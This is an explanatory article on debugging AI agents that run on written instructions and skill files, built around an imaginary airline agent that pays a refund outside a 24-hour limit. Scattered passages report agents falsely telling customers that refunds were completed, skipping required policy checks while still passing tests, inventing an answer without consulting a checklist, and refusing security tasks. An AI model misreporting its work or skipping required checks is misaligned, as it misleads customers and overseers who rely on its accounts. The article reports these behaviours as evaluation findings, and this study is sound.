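# Debugging AI Agents That Run on Written Instructions

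## Agents that run on written instructions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as looking up a booking or running a program, reads the result and chooses again. Businesses use agents to answer customers, to prepare insurance approvals and to write software. A few large developers train most of the models for general use, so the models have no information about a particular airline's refund rules or a particular bank's procedure for replacing a card. The business supplies these in writing, so much of the agent's behaviour depends on ordinary prose, which the model interprets again in every run.

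Debugging an agent that runs on written instructions means finding out why it did the wrong thing and fixing the cause. The cause may be in the instructions, which can omit a fact or constraint or state a rule unclearly, or in the model or the code around it. A developer who suspects the instructions has to decide which passage to edit. A passage is the smallest piece of text one would change on its own, usually a sentence, a rule or a short section.

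### One run, step by step

Ordinary code, called the harness, assembles the text that the model receives, runs the tools and stores the history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts together one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a particular piece of code. For a tool call, the harness runs the code, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message instead, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

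The prompt therefore keeps growing, and what the model read at the start is still in it at the fortieth step. But when a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the largest amount of text a model can handle in one call, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

An agent with a large stock of documents does not load them all at once. Many now keep their instructions in skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, reference documents and scripts that the agent loads when a task seems to call for it. The AI company Anthropic devised the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025, and IBM uses it in its own platform for building agents. Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out three stages of loading, and Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* follows them through a run in which a user wants help with a PDF form:

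1. The harness places the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that come before every conversation or task, at the head of the prompt. After it come the name and description of every installed skill, at roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). The instructions inside the skills are not there yet.
2. The user's message arrives. The model matches it against the descriptions, picks the PDF skill and makes a tool call to read that skill's main file, SKILL.md. The whole file enters the prompt.
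3. SKILL.md refers to a second file, forms.md, for filling in forms. Since the task involves a form, the model opens that file too.
4. The model starts on the task itself. It calls a tool, receives the result and continues until it has an answer.

The second and third stages depend on the model's choices. A description can have at most 1,024 characters, and the model has little else to go on when it decides whether to open the skill. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. If the agent never opens a file, the rules in that file cannot have guided the run.

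After a run, the developer has the trajectory, the recorded sequence of actions and results. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a list of pairs ⟨a₁, o₁⟩, ⟨a₂, o₂⟩, …, ⟨a_T, o_T⟩, where a_k is the action at step k and o_k is what the agent observed after taking it. A separate test then maps the whole list to an outcome, such as pass or fail.

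### What the texts contain and who writes them

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the system prompts of simulated service agents for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and other businesses. The airline's prompt starts with the current date and time, followed by rules for general conduct. The agent must list the details of any change and obtain an explicit yes before making it, and must pass the customer to a human only when the request is outside its powers. The prompt then describes the airline's data and gives the rules for booking, changing and cancelling flights. The same bullet points mix facts (an extra bag costs 50 dollars), procedures (obtain the user ID first) and prohibitions (no changes to basic economy flights).

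Some of these rules also exist in code. The airline agent comes from an older test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has a simulated customer and a database that the agent can read and change. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the software returns an error. Other rules depend entirely on the agent following the written instructions. The software returns no error if the agent gets the baggage allowance wrong, and the cancellation rules, which include a 24-hour limit, carry the warning "The API does not check these for the agent". The API is the set of functions the agent uses to reach the database.

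A SKILL.md file starts with a name and description, followed by free text. Agent Skills recommends step-by-step instructions, examples and common edge cases, in fewer than 500 lines, with detailed reference material in separate files. Anthropic compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) makes a similar point from inside Yahoo, which has 87 skills. Bakal argues that models have learned the conventions of public software but have not seen a company's private deployment procedures, compliance policies or incident response plans. Bakal also cites a survey of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents. The files mostly covered how to do the work, and only 14.5% included constraints on governance or security.

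An agent's knowledge library is all the prose it can consult, including skills, policies and reference documents. Libraries grow quickly. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes how one developer, a chemist by background, built a 108,000-line program with a coding agent. The instructions reached about 26,000 lines: a rules file of about 660 lines that the harness loaded in every session, 19 files for specialised agents and 34 documents for use on demand. Failures prompted much of this writing. When the agent kept getting the same area wrong and the developer was tired of explaining it again, the explanation was saved in a file.

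Customer service agents can need even more text. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave the support agent of an imaginary bank 698 documents, and a typical task required about 19 of them. The best model of early 2026 completed only a quarter of the tasks when it had to search for the documents itself. Even with exactly the right documents in the prompt, the best result was about 40%. Later models are stronger, but acting correctly on the right documents is a separate problem from finding them.

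People still write most system prompts. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners with agents in use or on trial. In 34% of the systems, people wrote the prompt by hand, in 45% they drafted it with a language model's help, and in 9% they used software that searches for better wording. About half the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens. A few were longer than 10,000, typically for agents that deal with outside customers and need many guardrails.

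Agents also write some of the text. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 real coding sessions and counted each time an agent searched for, read or wrote documentation. Instruction files for agents accounted for 35.4% of these events, and the agents' own plans and working notes for another 25.1%. So the text behind a single action can have several authors. Bolin explains that in Codex, OpenAI supplies the basic instructions, the user's configuration can add more, and files from several places add further instructions. Each item has a label showing how much weight the model should give it.

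### Why teams edit the text

The alternative is to retrain the model on examples of the behaviour the business wants, which changes the model's internal numbers, or weights. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 14 used models without retraining them. Teams said that retraining takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the supplier released a new version. They also preferred methods that they could understand and control, and that let them try changes quickly. Writing a prompt also takes less labour and much less expertise in machine learning, according to Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, so anyone who can write the refund policy can, in principle, correct it.

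Model upgrades can still cause problems for agents that run on written instructions. Some of the teams in the interviews had tuned their prompts so closely to one model that a newer one broke the agent's work, and they kept the old model running alongside it. The interviews also lean towards teams within the researchers' professional networks, so 14 in 20 is a rough guide. But the appeal of written instructions is easy to see, and they lead to a way of working that Liang and colleagues describe as continuous experimentation, a repeated cycle of changing the wording, running the agent and looking at the output.

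### Failure, fault and fault localisation

Programmers have worked like this for decades, with better tools, and their vocabulary is useful here. A failure is behaviour that differs from what was wanted. A fault is the defect in the text, code or model that causes a failure. Fault localisation means finding the fault before repairing it.

Suppose an airline refunds tickets only within 24 hours of purchase, and a programmer writes this function to apply the rule:

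```python
1  def refund_allowed(purchased, now):
2      age = now - purchased
3      return age.days <= 24
```

A customer asks for a refund on a ticket bought nine days ago. The function returns "True" and the airline pays, which is the failure. To find the fault, the programmer runs the function again with the same two dates and looks at the values along the way. Line 2 correctly gives an age of nine days. The fault is in line 3, which compares the number of days with 24, although the rule is in hours. Changing that line to `return age <= timedelta(hours=24)` makes the function reject the nine-day-old ticket and still accept one bought this morning.

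Line 3 runs for every request, but it gives a wrong answer only for tickets more than 24 hours and less than 25 days old. The function correctly refuses a ticket bought two months ago, so a programmer who tested only that case might conclude that the code was sound. In larger programs, developers compare many tests. They record which parts of the code each test runs and suspect the parts that appear more often in failing tests than in passing ones. Ge and colleagues took their method for skills from this practice.

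### The airline refund

An imaginary airline uses an agent to do the same job on its website. On 12 March, a customer asks for a refund on a ticket bought on 3 March because their plans have changed. As before, the airline allows refunds only within 24 hours of purchase. The agent refunds the ticket in full.

The agent's system prompt is about a page long. It contains the agent's role, the current date and time, and instructions to follow the airline's policies, to obtain the customer's agreement before changing a booking and to hand over to a human when a request goes beyond its powers. Refunds themselves are a matter for the library, which has four short documents:

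| Document | What it covers | Who maintains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund skill (a SKILL.md file) | The steps for a refund request: find the booking, check that the ticket qualifies, state the amount, obtain a yes, pay | The agent's developers |
| Refund policy | Which tickets the airline refunds, and until when | The legal department |
| Fare guide | The types of ticket and what each includes | The sales department |
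| Service guide | How to address customers, and when to offer a voucher | The customer service team |

The agent has one tool that looks up a booking and another that pays a refund. The payment tool does not check the date of purchase. In the trajectory, the agent opens the refund skill and then the refund policy. It looks up the booking, and the result includes the purchase date, 3 March. It tells the customer that the ticket qualifies for a full refund, the customer agrees, and the agent calls the payment tool. It never opens the fare guide or the service guide.

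Researchers have recorded very similar runs with simulated airlines. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reproduces one in which the date is 15 May and the customer booked on 12 May. The agent states both dates, says the booking was made within the last 24 hours and, after the customer confirms, cancels it and refunds $490. In a run from *MemComposer* (2026), the customer's only reason is a change of plan. That agent also cites the 24-hour window and refunds $104, against the policy. A self-review attached to this run gives the "root cause" as a failure to verify that the customer's reason was eligible. This diagnosis identifies a step in the conversation, but no sentence in the policy that a developer could edit.

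The imaginary airline could put the corrected three-line function inside its payment tool, which would stop the tool from paying ineligible refunds of this kind. But the agent might keep promising refunds that the tool then refused, and the developers still wouldn't know why it had judged a nine-day-old ticket to be eligible. To find out, they have a page of system prompt, four documents and a trajectory, which shows which files the agent opened but not which sentences it relied on. The function's fault was in line 3, and anyone could check this by changing that line and running the code again. It is less clear what it would mean to identify a faulty passage in the prompt or documents.

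## How developers recognise that an agent has misbehaved

Before the airline's developers can look for a faulty passage, they have to find out that the agent paid a refund it should have refused. Nothing in the run alerts them, because both tools worked and the customer left satisfied. A conventional program often stops with an error message near the place where it went wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and the effects of a bad decision may not appear until many steps later.

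Error messages come from ordinary code, and the airline's payment tool has no code that checks the purchase date, so it raises no error about the date. Levert (2026), in *Debugging Declarative Agent Failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, describes two failures of workplace agents, only one of which produces an error. In the first, the agent calls a company system with the wrong credentials, and the record shows error code 401. In the second, a new employee asks what is left on their onboarding checklist, and the agent invents a plausible answer without making a call to consult the checklist, so there is no failed call to record.

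An agent's own account of a run is unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs of simulated customer service agents. In 36% of them, the agent told the customer that it had completed an action, such as a refund, when the database showed that it had not. The share was close to half for an airline and a shop, but only 3% for a telephone company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Only the telephone company allowed this check, so the difference may have another cause.

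### Code, reference answers and human readers

In software testing, a test oracle is a way of deciding whether a program behaved correctly. The oracle for the three-line refund function is trivial, since the function should return "False" for a nine-day-old ticket. An agent, however, may word its refusal in many acceptable ways and may reach it through different steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* proposes that a task is clear enough to grade if two experts working separately should reach the same verdict.

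Where possible, developers use code to check whether an agent has misbehaved. After the run, a short script searches the airline's database for a refund on the nine-day-old ticket and fails the run if it finds one. This check is fast and cheap, gives the same result every time, and doesn't depend on what the agent said. Anthropic advises checking the outcome this way rather than the exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee.

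Automatic checks can be wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs on websites and desktop software that automatic checks had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them, the check had rejected a valid result. In another 4.7%, the task was broken; one required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Checks that compared the agent's answer with expected text wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs on one set of websites, while checks on the records of a business system made no errors in 24 runs. The audit covered only runs marked as failures, so it doesn't show how often checks wrongly pass a run.

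An agent can also pass a test despite skipping required steps. If a script checks only the final database, an agent that refunds a ticket bought that morning will pass even if it never checked the purchase date. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on the simulated airline and shop of τ-bench, where 27% to 78% of the runs counted as successes broke the required procedure, for instance by skipping a policy check. A script also checks against only one reading of the policy. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's rules that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic regards this as the better solution, but an airline that wanted the loophole closed might disagree.

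A reference answer, which a person or a model writes in advance, works well for questions such as the price of an extra bag. But the reference can be wrong, or the grader can reject a correct answer written in a different form. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". After Anthropic repaired the test and put the model in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case at IBM, involving questions about documents. The team re-examined the reference answers, brought the automatic grading closer to experts' opinions and dropped unreliable measures. The correctness scores of four unchanged models rose by 14 to 16 points, but because the team made these repairs together, it is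 unknown how much of the gain came from the reference answers. The team also offers a useful warning sign, which is that when several different models fail the same questions, developers have reason to suspect the questions before the models.

Human experts can recognise errors that no script anticipates, and Anthropic treats their judgement as the standard for calibrating other graders. But experts are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues had nine graduate students judge whether agents operating a smartphone had completed their tasks. Even with only success and failure to choose between, two students judging the same run agreed 88.4% of the time.

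### A second model as judge

Nobody can read every run, so many teams have a second language model grade the agent from its trajectory. In studies, these graders have performed anywhere from near-human level to little better than guessing.

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more favourable results for agreement between an AI judge and a human. The benchmark has 842 tasks derived from published skills, each with a checklist covering both the finished work and the procedure. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could inspect the agent's files as well as the trajectory. On a sample of 941 checklist decisions, it agreed with a human 96% of the time. Two runs of the same judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human.

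Raw agreement can flatter a judge when most runs succeed. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 100 runs, which can be read as follows. Human and judge both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree about the other 10, five in each direction. They agree on 90%, yet the judge has caught only half of the ten failures that the human found. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

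κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When two raters each pass 90% of the runs, they would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge in *SkillForgeBench* reached a kappa of 0.90.

But when Li and colleagues replaced the judge with Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, the scores fell. The average share of checklist items about the finished work that the best agent satisfied dropped only from 82% to 78%. The share of tasks on which it satisfied every item dropped from 52% to 30%, because one extra "no" from the judge fails the whole task. The ranking of the three agents they compared stayed the same. A developer can reasonably compare two versions of an agent using a judge, as long as the same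 judge scores both, but should be wary of taking its score as the true success rate.

Wang and colleagues tested six ways of setting up a judge with five models. Accuracy against the human labels ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Some models tended to fail good runs and others to pass bad ones, so the choice of judge affects the kind of mistakes made as well as how many.

Advani's results on false claims of success are much worse. They are reported as AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false claim of success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Five judge models, tested with several prompts, never exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt contained the full task specification. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models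 may do better. They also saw only the transcript, whereas the judge in *SkillForgeBench* could open the files.

The wording of the question given to a judge model also seems to matter. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judge models with human annotators on 200 runs of coding agents. The models agreed strongly with the humans on specific points, such as the agent's reading of files, but had difficulty deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), judges that received written notes on each sub-goal reached a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, though the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. So "Did the agent pay a refund on a ticket more than 24 hours old?" is a better question for a judge than "Did the agent handle the request correctly?" A script can also answer the first question, and Anthropic recommends using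 code wherever it is sufficient. For other checks, it suggests using a separate judge for each aspect of the work, allowing judges to answer "Unknown", and regularly comparing their judgments with those of human experts.

### Complaints

Users notice problems that no test covers. But according to Anthropic, their reports are sparse, lean towards severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong. The company at first found it hard to distinguish complaints about its coding agent Claude Code in spring 2026 from normal variation. Users are also more likely to report errors that hurt them. A customer wrongly refused a refund will write to the airline, but a customer granted one nine days after the deadline has no reason to. The airline is more likely to learn of that error from its accounts department.

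A complaint is most useful when developers can find the run it refers to. Huo and colleagues recommend linking each report to its trajectory, so that investigators can see what the agent did instead of relying only on the customer's memory.

### Reading trajectories

Scripts and judges find the errors that somebody thought to look for, so developers read runs to find the others. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 attempts at computer security exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. More than half the time, two others disobeyed an instruction to call a tool in every turn. In a table of success rates, all of this would have looked like lack of skill.

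*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a procedure borrowed from the social sciences. Someone who knows the business reads a varied set of trajectories, writes a free-form note on each problem without preset categories, and then sorts the notes into groups. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) suggests starting with 100 trajectories and personally annotating at least the first 30.

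At the airline, the notes might include "refunded a ticket nine days old", "said 24 hours but the dates are three days apart", "promised a refund before looking up the booking" and "gave the wrong baggage fee". The first two probably belong together. The third might join them or form its own group, depending on whether the agent ever checked the date. These groups are based on behaviour, so two errors in the same group may have different causes.

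A language model can help with the sorting, but it may group together problems that should be kept separate. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a product whose users keep mentioning "lag". A model files these comments under general performance problems, and the team never notices that users keep complaining about slow responses. This is one reason to write the first notes by hand.

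A random sample shows how common each problem is, but it may contain few examples of a rare one, so some teams add runs that look suspicious. Advani trained a simple statistical classifier on the words in the agents' messages. The tenth of runs it rated most suspicious contained 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge model. Half of those runs were false alarms, so a person still had to read them. A classifier trained on the airline runs also worked much less well on the shop runs.

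Each group then becomes one or more test cases. For the late refunds, a test case consists of a simulated customer, a booking made on 3 March, a current date of 12 March and a script that checks afterwards whether a refund was issued. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a good start. It also recommends testing cases where the behaviour should not occur. To test its chatbot's web search, it needed both questions that called for a search and questions that did not, since a team that tests only the first kind may end up with a model that searches for everything. The airline likewise needs a test case with a ticket bought that morning, which the agent should refund, because otherwise an agent that refuses every request would pass.

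Reading transcripts also reveals when a test is measuring the wrong thing. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts how an Anthropic employee, Buleandra, was about to report that a new model had done much better at a database task. The transcripts showed that the model habitually limited the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, most of the improvement disappeared.

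### What tracing tools record

Developers usually read trajectories in a tracing tool, which stores each run and displays it step by step. The tool Levert describes for Microsoft's Copilot adds a card to every reply. The card lists the knowledge sources the agent consulted, the functions that matched the user's request, those the software selected, and the full request and response for each call. With it, a developer can tell within minutes whether the agent never called the company's system or called it and got an error.

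For the airline refund, a trace would show which files the agent opened and which calls it made, but not whether the model overlooked the 24-hour rule, misunderstood it or miscounted the days. The trace also does not mark the step that caused the run to fail, so developers have to work that out separately.

Logs sometimes omit what a tool returned or what was on the screen, and then nobody can reconstruct why the agent took its next action. Dong and colleagues could not reach a verdict on 5 of their 150 runs for lack of evidence, although they had chosen runs with full records of actions and screenshots. Huo and colleagues note that tracing tools are generally separate from the software that runs a team's tests, so a developer who spots a bad sequence of actions in a trace seldom writes an automatic check for it.

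### Fault or chance

Suppose the developers repeat the nine-day refund request with the same documents, and this time the agent refuses. A language model normally chooses its words with some randomness, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge after a few words and end differently. Neither result shows whether the documents are faulty. A sentence with two possible readings might mislead the model in only three runs out of ten, and the model may occasionally make a mistake even with perfect instructions. The developers need to know how often the agent fails, and whether that rate changes when they change the text.

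Jarmak shows that single runs can mislead. One configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 points on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because of a 0.3-point advantage on one task. When Jarmak ran each configuration three more times, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task vanished. Jarmak also reports that Bjarnason and colleagues studied 60,000 runs on a standard programming test and found that the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between passes through the test. Setting the model's randomness to zero did not remove the variation.

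Two measures describe success over repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.9³ = 72.9%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can try three times and keep the version that works. For an airline, pass^3 is the better measure, because each customer gets one attempt and expects the rules to be the same for everyone.

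The two measures also help to separate steady failures from intermittent ones. For example, an agent might have an average success rate of 90% across ten test cases. If it succeeds 90% of the time on every case, average pass^3 is 72.9%, as above. If it always succeeds on nine cases and always fails on the tenth, average pass@3 and pass^3 are both 90%. The repeated failure on the tenth case suggests a persistent cause, though that cause may be a broken test.

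### How many runs are enough

An error that occurs in 5% of runs is easy to miss. The probability of not seeing it in n independent runs is 0.95^n, so a developer who reads 20 trajectories has a 36% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs to read 59 trajectories. For an error that occurs in 1% of runs, the number rises to 299.

Comparing two versions of the instructions takes more. Suppose the old version succeeds with probability p₁ and the new one with p₂. A standard approximation for the number of runs of each version is

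n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits to 5% the risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, when none exists. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the test's power, of detecting a real difference of the stated size. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

The formula assumes that the grader is always right. A grader that makes mistakes reduces the measured difference between the versions. If it correctly recognises 90% of successes and 90% of failures, true success rates of 90% and 70% appear as 82% and 66%, and the developer needs almost twice as many runs to tell the versions apart.

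| True change in success rate | Runs per version, perfect grader | Runs per version, grader right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% to 70% | about 59 | about 115 |
| 90% to 80% | about 197 | about 417 |
| 90% to 87% | about 1,770 | about 4,220 |

It is practical to run a short customer conversation 59 times, but few teams will run each version 1,770 times whenever somebody rewords a sentence. Small regressions, where a revision introduces failures into behaviour that used to be right, can therefore easily go unnoticed. Jarmak advises deciding beforehand the smallest change that would affect the decision, and calculating the number of runs from that. Testing both versions on the same cases also helps, because some cases are hard for any version and comparing the results case by case removes much of the variation this causes.

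The runs must also cover the situations that matter. Fifty-nine repeats of the nine-day request give a good estimate of how the agent handles that request, but little evidence of how it handles a ticket bought 25 hours ago or a customer who gives a different reason for cancelling.

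## Missing knowledge, unclear wording and absent constraints

Suppose the airline's developers have repeated the nine-day refund request sixty times, and the agent paid in most of the runs. A rare slip by the model no longer explains the refund, so they turn to the text. It helps to define the faults they may find there by the smallest change that would have prevented the failure:

- Missing knowledge: the library lacks a fact that the agent needed. The smallest repair adds the fact.
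- Unclear wording: the library has a passage on the matter, but competent readers disagree about what it means. The smallest repair rewords the passage until they agree.
- Absent constraint: the facts are there and readers agree on them, but no rule forbids the wrong action or orders the step that would have prevented it. The smallest repair adds a rule.

A competent reader knows the business and has only the text that the agent had. The developers can give the refund policy to three colleagues in customer service and ask each one separately whether a nine-day-old ticket qualifies. If their answers differ, the wording is unclear, regardless of what the agent did.

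### Three versions of the refund policy

The airline's refund policy could contain any of these sentences:

| Sentence in the policy | Fault | Smallest repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The airline refunds tickets in full to the original payment card." | Missing knowledge | Add the 24-hour limit |
| "The airline refunds recent bookings in full." | Unclear wording | Replace "recent bookings" with "tickets bought in the last 24 hours" |
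| "The airline refunds tickets in full within 24 hours of purchase." | Absent constraint | Order the agent to compare the purchase time with the current time before it promises a refund |

Each version could lead to the late refund of 12 March.

These categories can overlap. Clarifying "recent bookings" means adding a number, and if 24 hours appears nowhere else in the library, the policy is missing a fact as well as a clear phrase. "Within 24 hours of booking" is more purely a wording problem because it includes the number but leaves the starting point unclear. If a customer bought a ticket on 3 March and changed the flight on 12 March, readers could count from either date.

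The version with the clear limit is even harder to classify. The refund skill already has a step for checking that the ticket qualifies. Most people would take that to include the date, so one could argue that the constraint exists and the model failed to follow it. But an agent that checks only the type of fare has also carried out the step, in a loose sense. If adding an explicit instruction to check the date prevents the failure, the developers have fixed the problem, but they can still disagree about whether the old text was at fault.

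Suppose they add one sentence to the refund skill: "Before promising a refund, subtract the purchase time from the current time, and refuse if the result is more than 24 hours." This would fix all three versions, because it states the limit, replaces "recent" with a number and tells the agent to make the comparison. When the agent starts refusing late requests, the developers know that the sentence helped, but not which part of it. In the three-line refund function, by contrast, correcting the comparison in line 3 both fixed the failure and showed where the fault was.

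To learn more, they can reread the old text or run insertion tests, which add one part of the sentence at a time and measure what changes. This may be worth the effort because, if the policy still contains "recent bookings", any other skill that relies on it will encounter the same phrase. Different people also make the repairs, since the legal department maintains the policy and the developers maintain the skill.

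*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) divides these faults differently. It has one category for ambiguous instructions and another for prompts that lack needed details or success criteria, which would include both missing facts and absent constraints. It lists conflicting instructions and wrong facts separately.

### Requirements that the model guesses

An omission does not always cause a failure, because the model may supply what the text leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of the requirements for its job and omitted the rest. Scripts and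 judge models then checked the output against all 20.

On average, the models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt omitted it. But in 41.1% of cases they met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), and worst on conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather (22.9%). The refund limit is also conditional, because it changes the right answer only for tickets more than a day old. A developer therefore has little reason to expect the model to apply it when the prompt omits it.

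An omission can therefore do no harm for months and then cause failures when the supplier updates the model. Yang and colleagues found that compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after a model update, almost twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, one minor update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to produce it. Although only the model has changed in such cases, the developer's smallest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt.

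Models meet a smaller share of requirements when a prompt states many of them. The models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt contained only one. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better. Developers also seem to choose poorly what to include, since the models would have followed 65.2% of the requirements in real developers' prompts without being told. Using software to search for the best set of requirements to state made the prompts 41% to 45% shorter and raised accuracy by 3.8%.

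### Wrong, outdated and excessive text

Some failures come from what the text contains. Suppose the airline's service guide includes the sentence "Offer a full refund when a customer's plans change," which contradicts the 24-hour limit even though each passage is clear by itself. Adding another fact would not resolve the contradiction. Somebody has to decide which passage takes priority, then delete or limit the other.

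Text that was once correct can become outdated. If the airline extends the limit to 48 hours and nobody edits the policy, the agent will turn away customers who are entitled to a refund. Showing the policy to colleagues will not reveal this fault, because they will all agree on the wrong answer. Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) note in *SkillLens* that the first version of a skill may omit critical assumptions or stop working when a tool changes. In their example, a skill for drawing figures works for the scientific journal it was written for, but applies that journal's formatting rules to a figure meant for another. The developer must then either revise the shared instructions or create a separate version.

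Procedure is excessive when the instructions require more work than the task needs. The agent may still reach the right result, but take longer and cost more, or it may run out of time first. The smallest fix is to remove an instruction or restrict it to the cases that need it.

### Documents that the agent never opened

A fact can be correct and clearly worded but be in a library file that the agent did not open. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied how this happens as a library grows. The researchers used 82 tasks with known relevant skills, kept those skills installed and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. Three freely available models opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when nothing was added and 27.4% when 1,000 irrelevant skills were added. In about half the runs with 1,000 additions, the models opened no skills.

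The models could still recognise the right skills. When the researchers asked them to select skills without doing the task, they picked 73.9% of the relevant ones from a list that included the same 1,000 irrelevant skills. In a smaller test on ten tasks, hiding the descriptions of the irrelevant skills raised the share of relevant skills opened from 18.3% to 63.3%. So the descriptions of a thousand other skills may keep an agent from opening the refund skill, and a developer who examines only the refund skill will find nothing wrong with it.

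Success rates can hide an agent's failure to open relevant skills. On 37 of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the relevant skills without the additions and 30.9% with them, but its success rate, with three attempts allowed per task, fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. It could often complete a task without the skill. A trace shows whether the agent opened a file, but *Skill Roulette* (2026) points out that somebody still has to judge whether it should have. Logs can also understate how much documentation an agent receives. Gao and Chen found recorded contact with documentation in only 56.7% of the coding sessions they studied, but the logs do not show files that the harness loads at the start of a session.

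Recent agents seem to read skills more reliably. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), agents running on models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 read a skill in at least 93% of runs. The choice of model can matter more than anything in the text. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) compared two models with the same harness and the same 83 skills. GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none, and it opened almost none in other harnesses.

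### Causes outside the text

The late refund can have other causes even if nothing is wrong with the documents. The model may read the 24-hour limit, note both dates and still count nine days as within it. The lookup tool may return the date of the last change to the booking instead of the purchase date. In a long conversation, the harness may shorten the history and drop the limit. The error may also be in the agent's environment (the systems and data it works with), for instance if the airline's database has the wrong purchase date.

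Developers need a way to decide which failures call for an edit. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, wrote such a rule for a system at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which a language model reviews users' runs and revises a shared set of skills. The model must sort each failure by its cause:

- If the skill contained wrong, missing or misleading guidance, edit the skill.
- If the agent misused the skill, did not read it properly or ran out of context, leave the skill alone.
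- If an outside service was unstable, add at most a brief note.

A skill that already contains the correct information counts as sound, even if the agent failed to use it. This rule is meant to prevent bad edits to good text. Suppose a skill gives the right format for a request, but the agent guesses a wrong one and later finds the right one in the program's source code. A careless reviser might replace the format with advice to read the source code. Ma and colleagues explicitly forbid this and tell the model to make no edit when in doubt.

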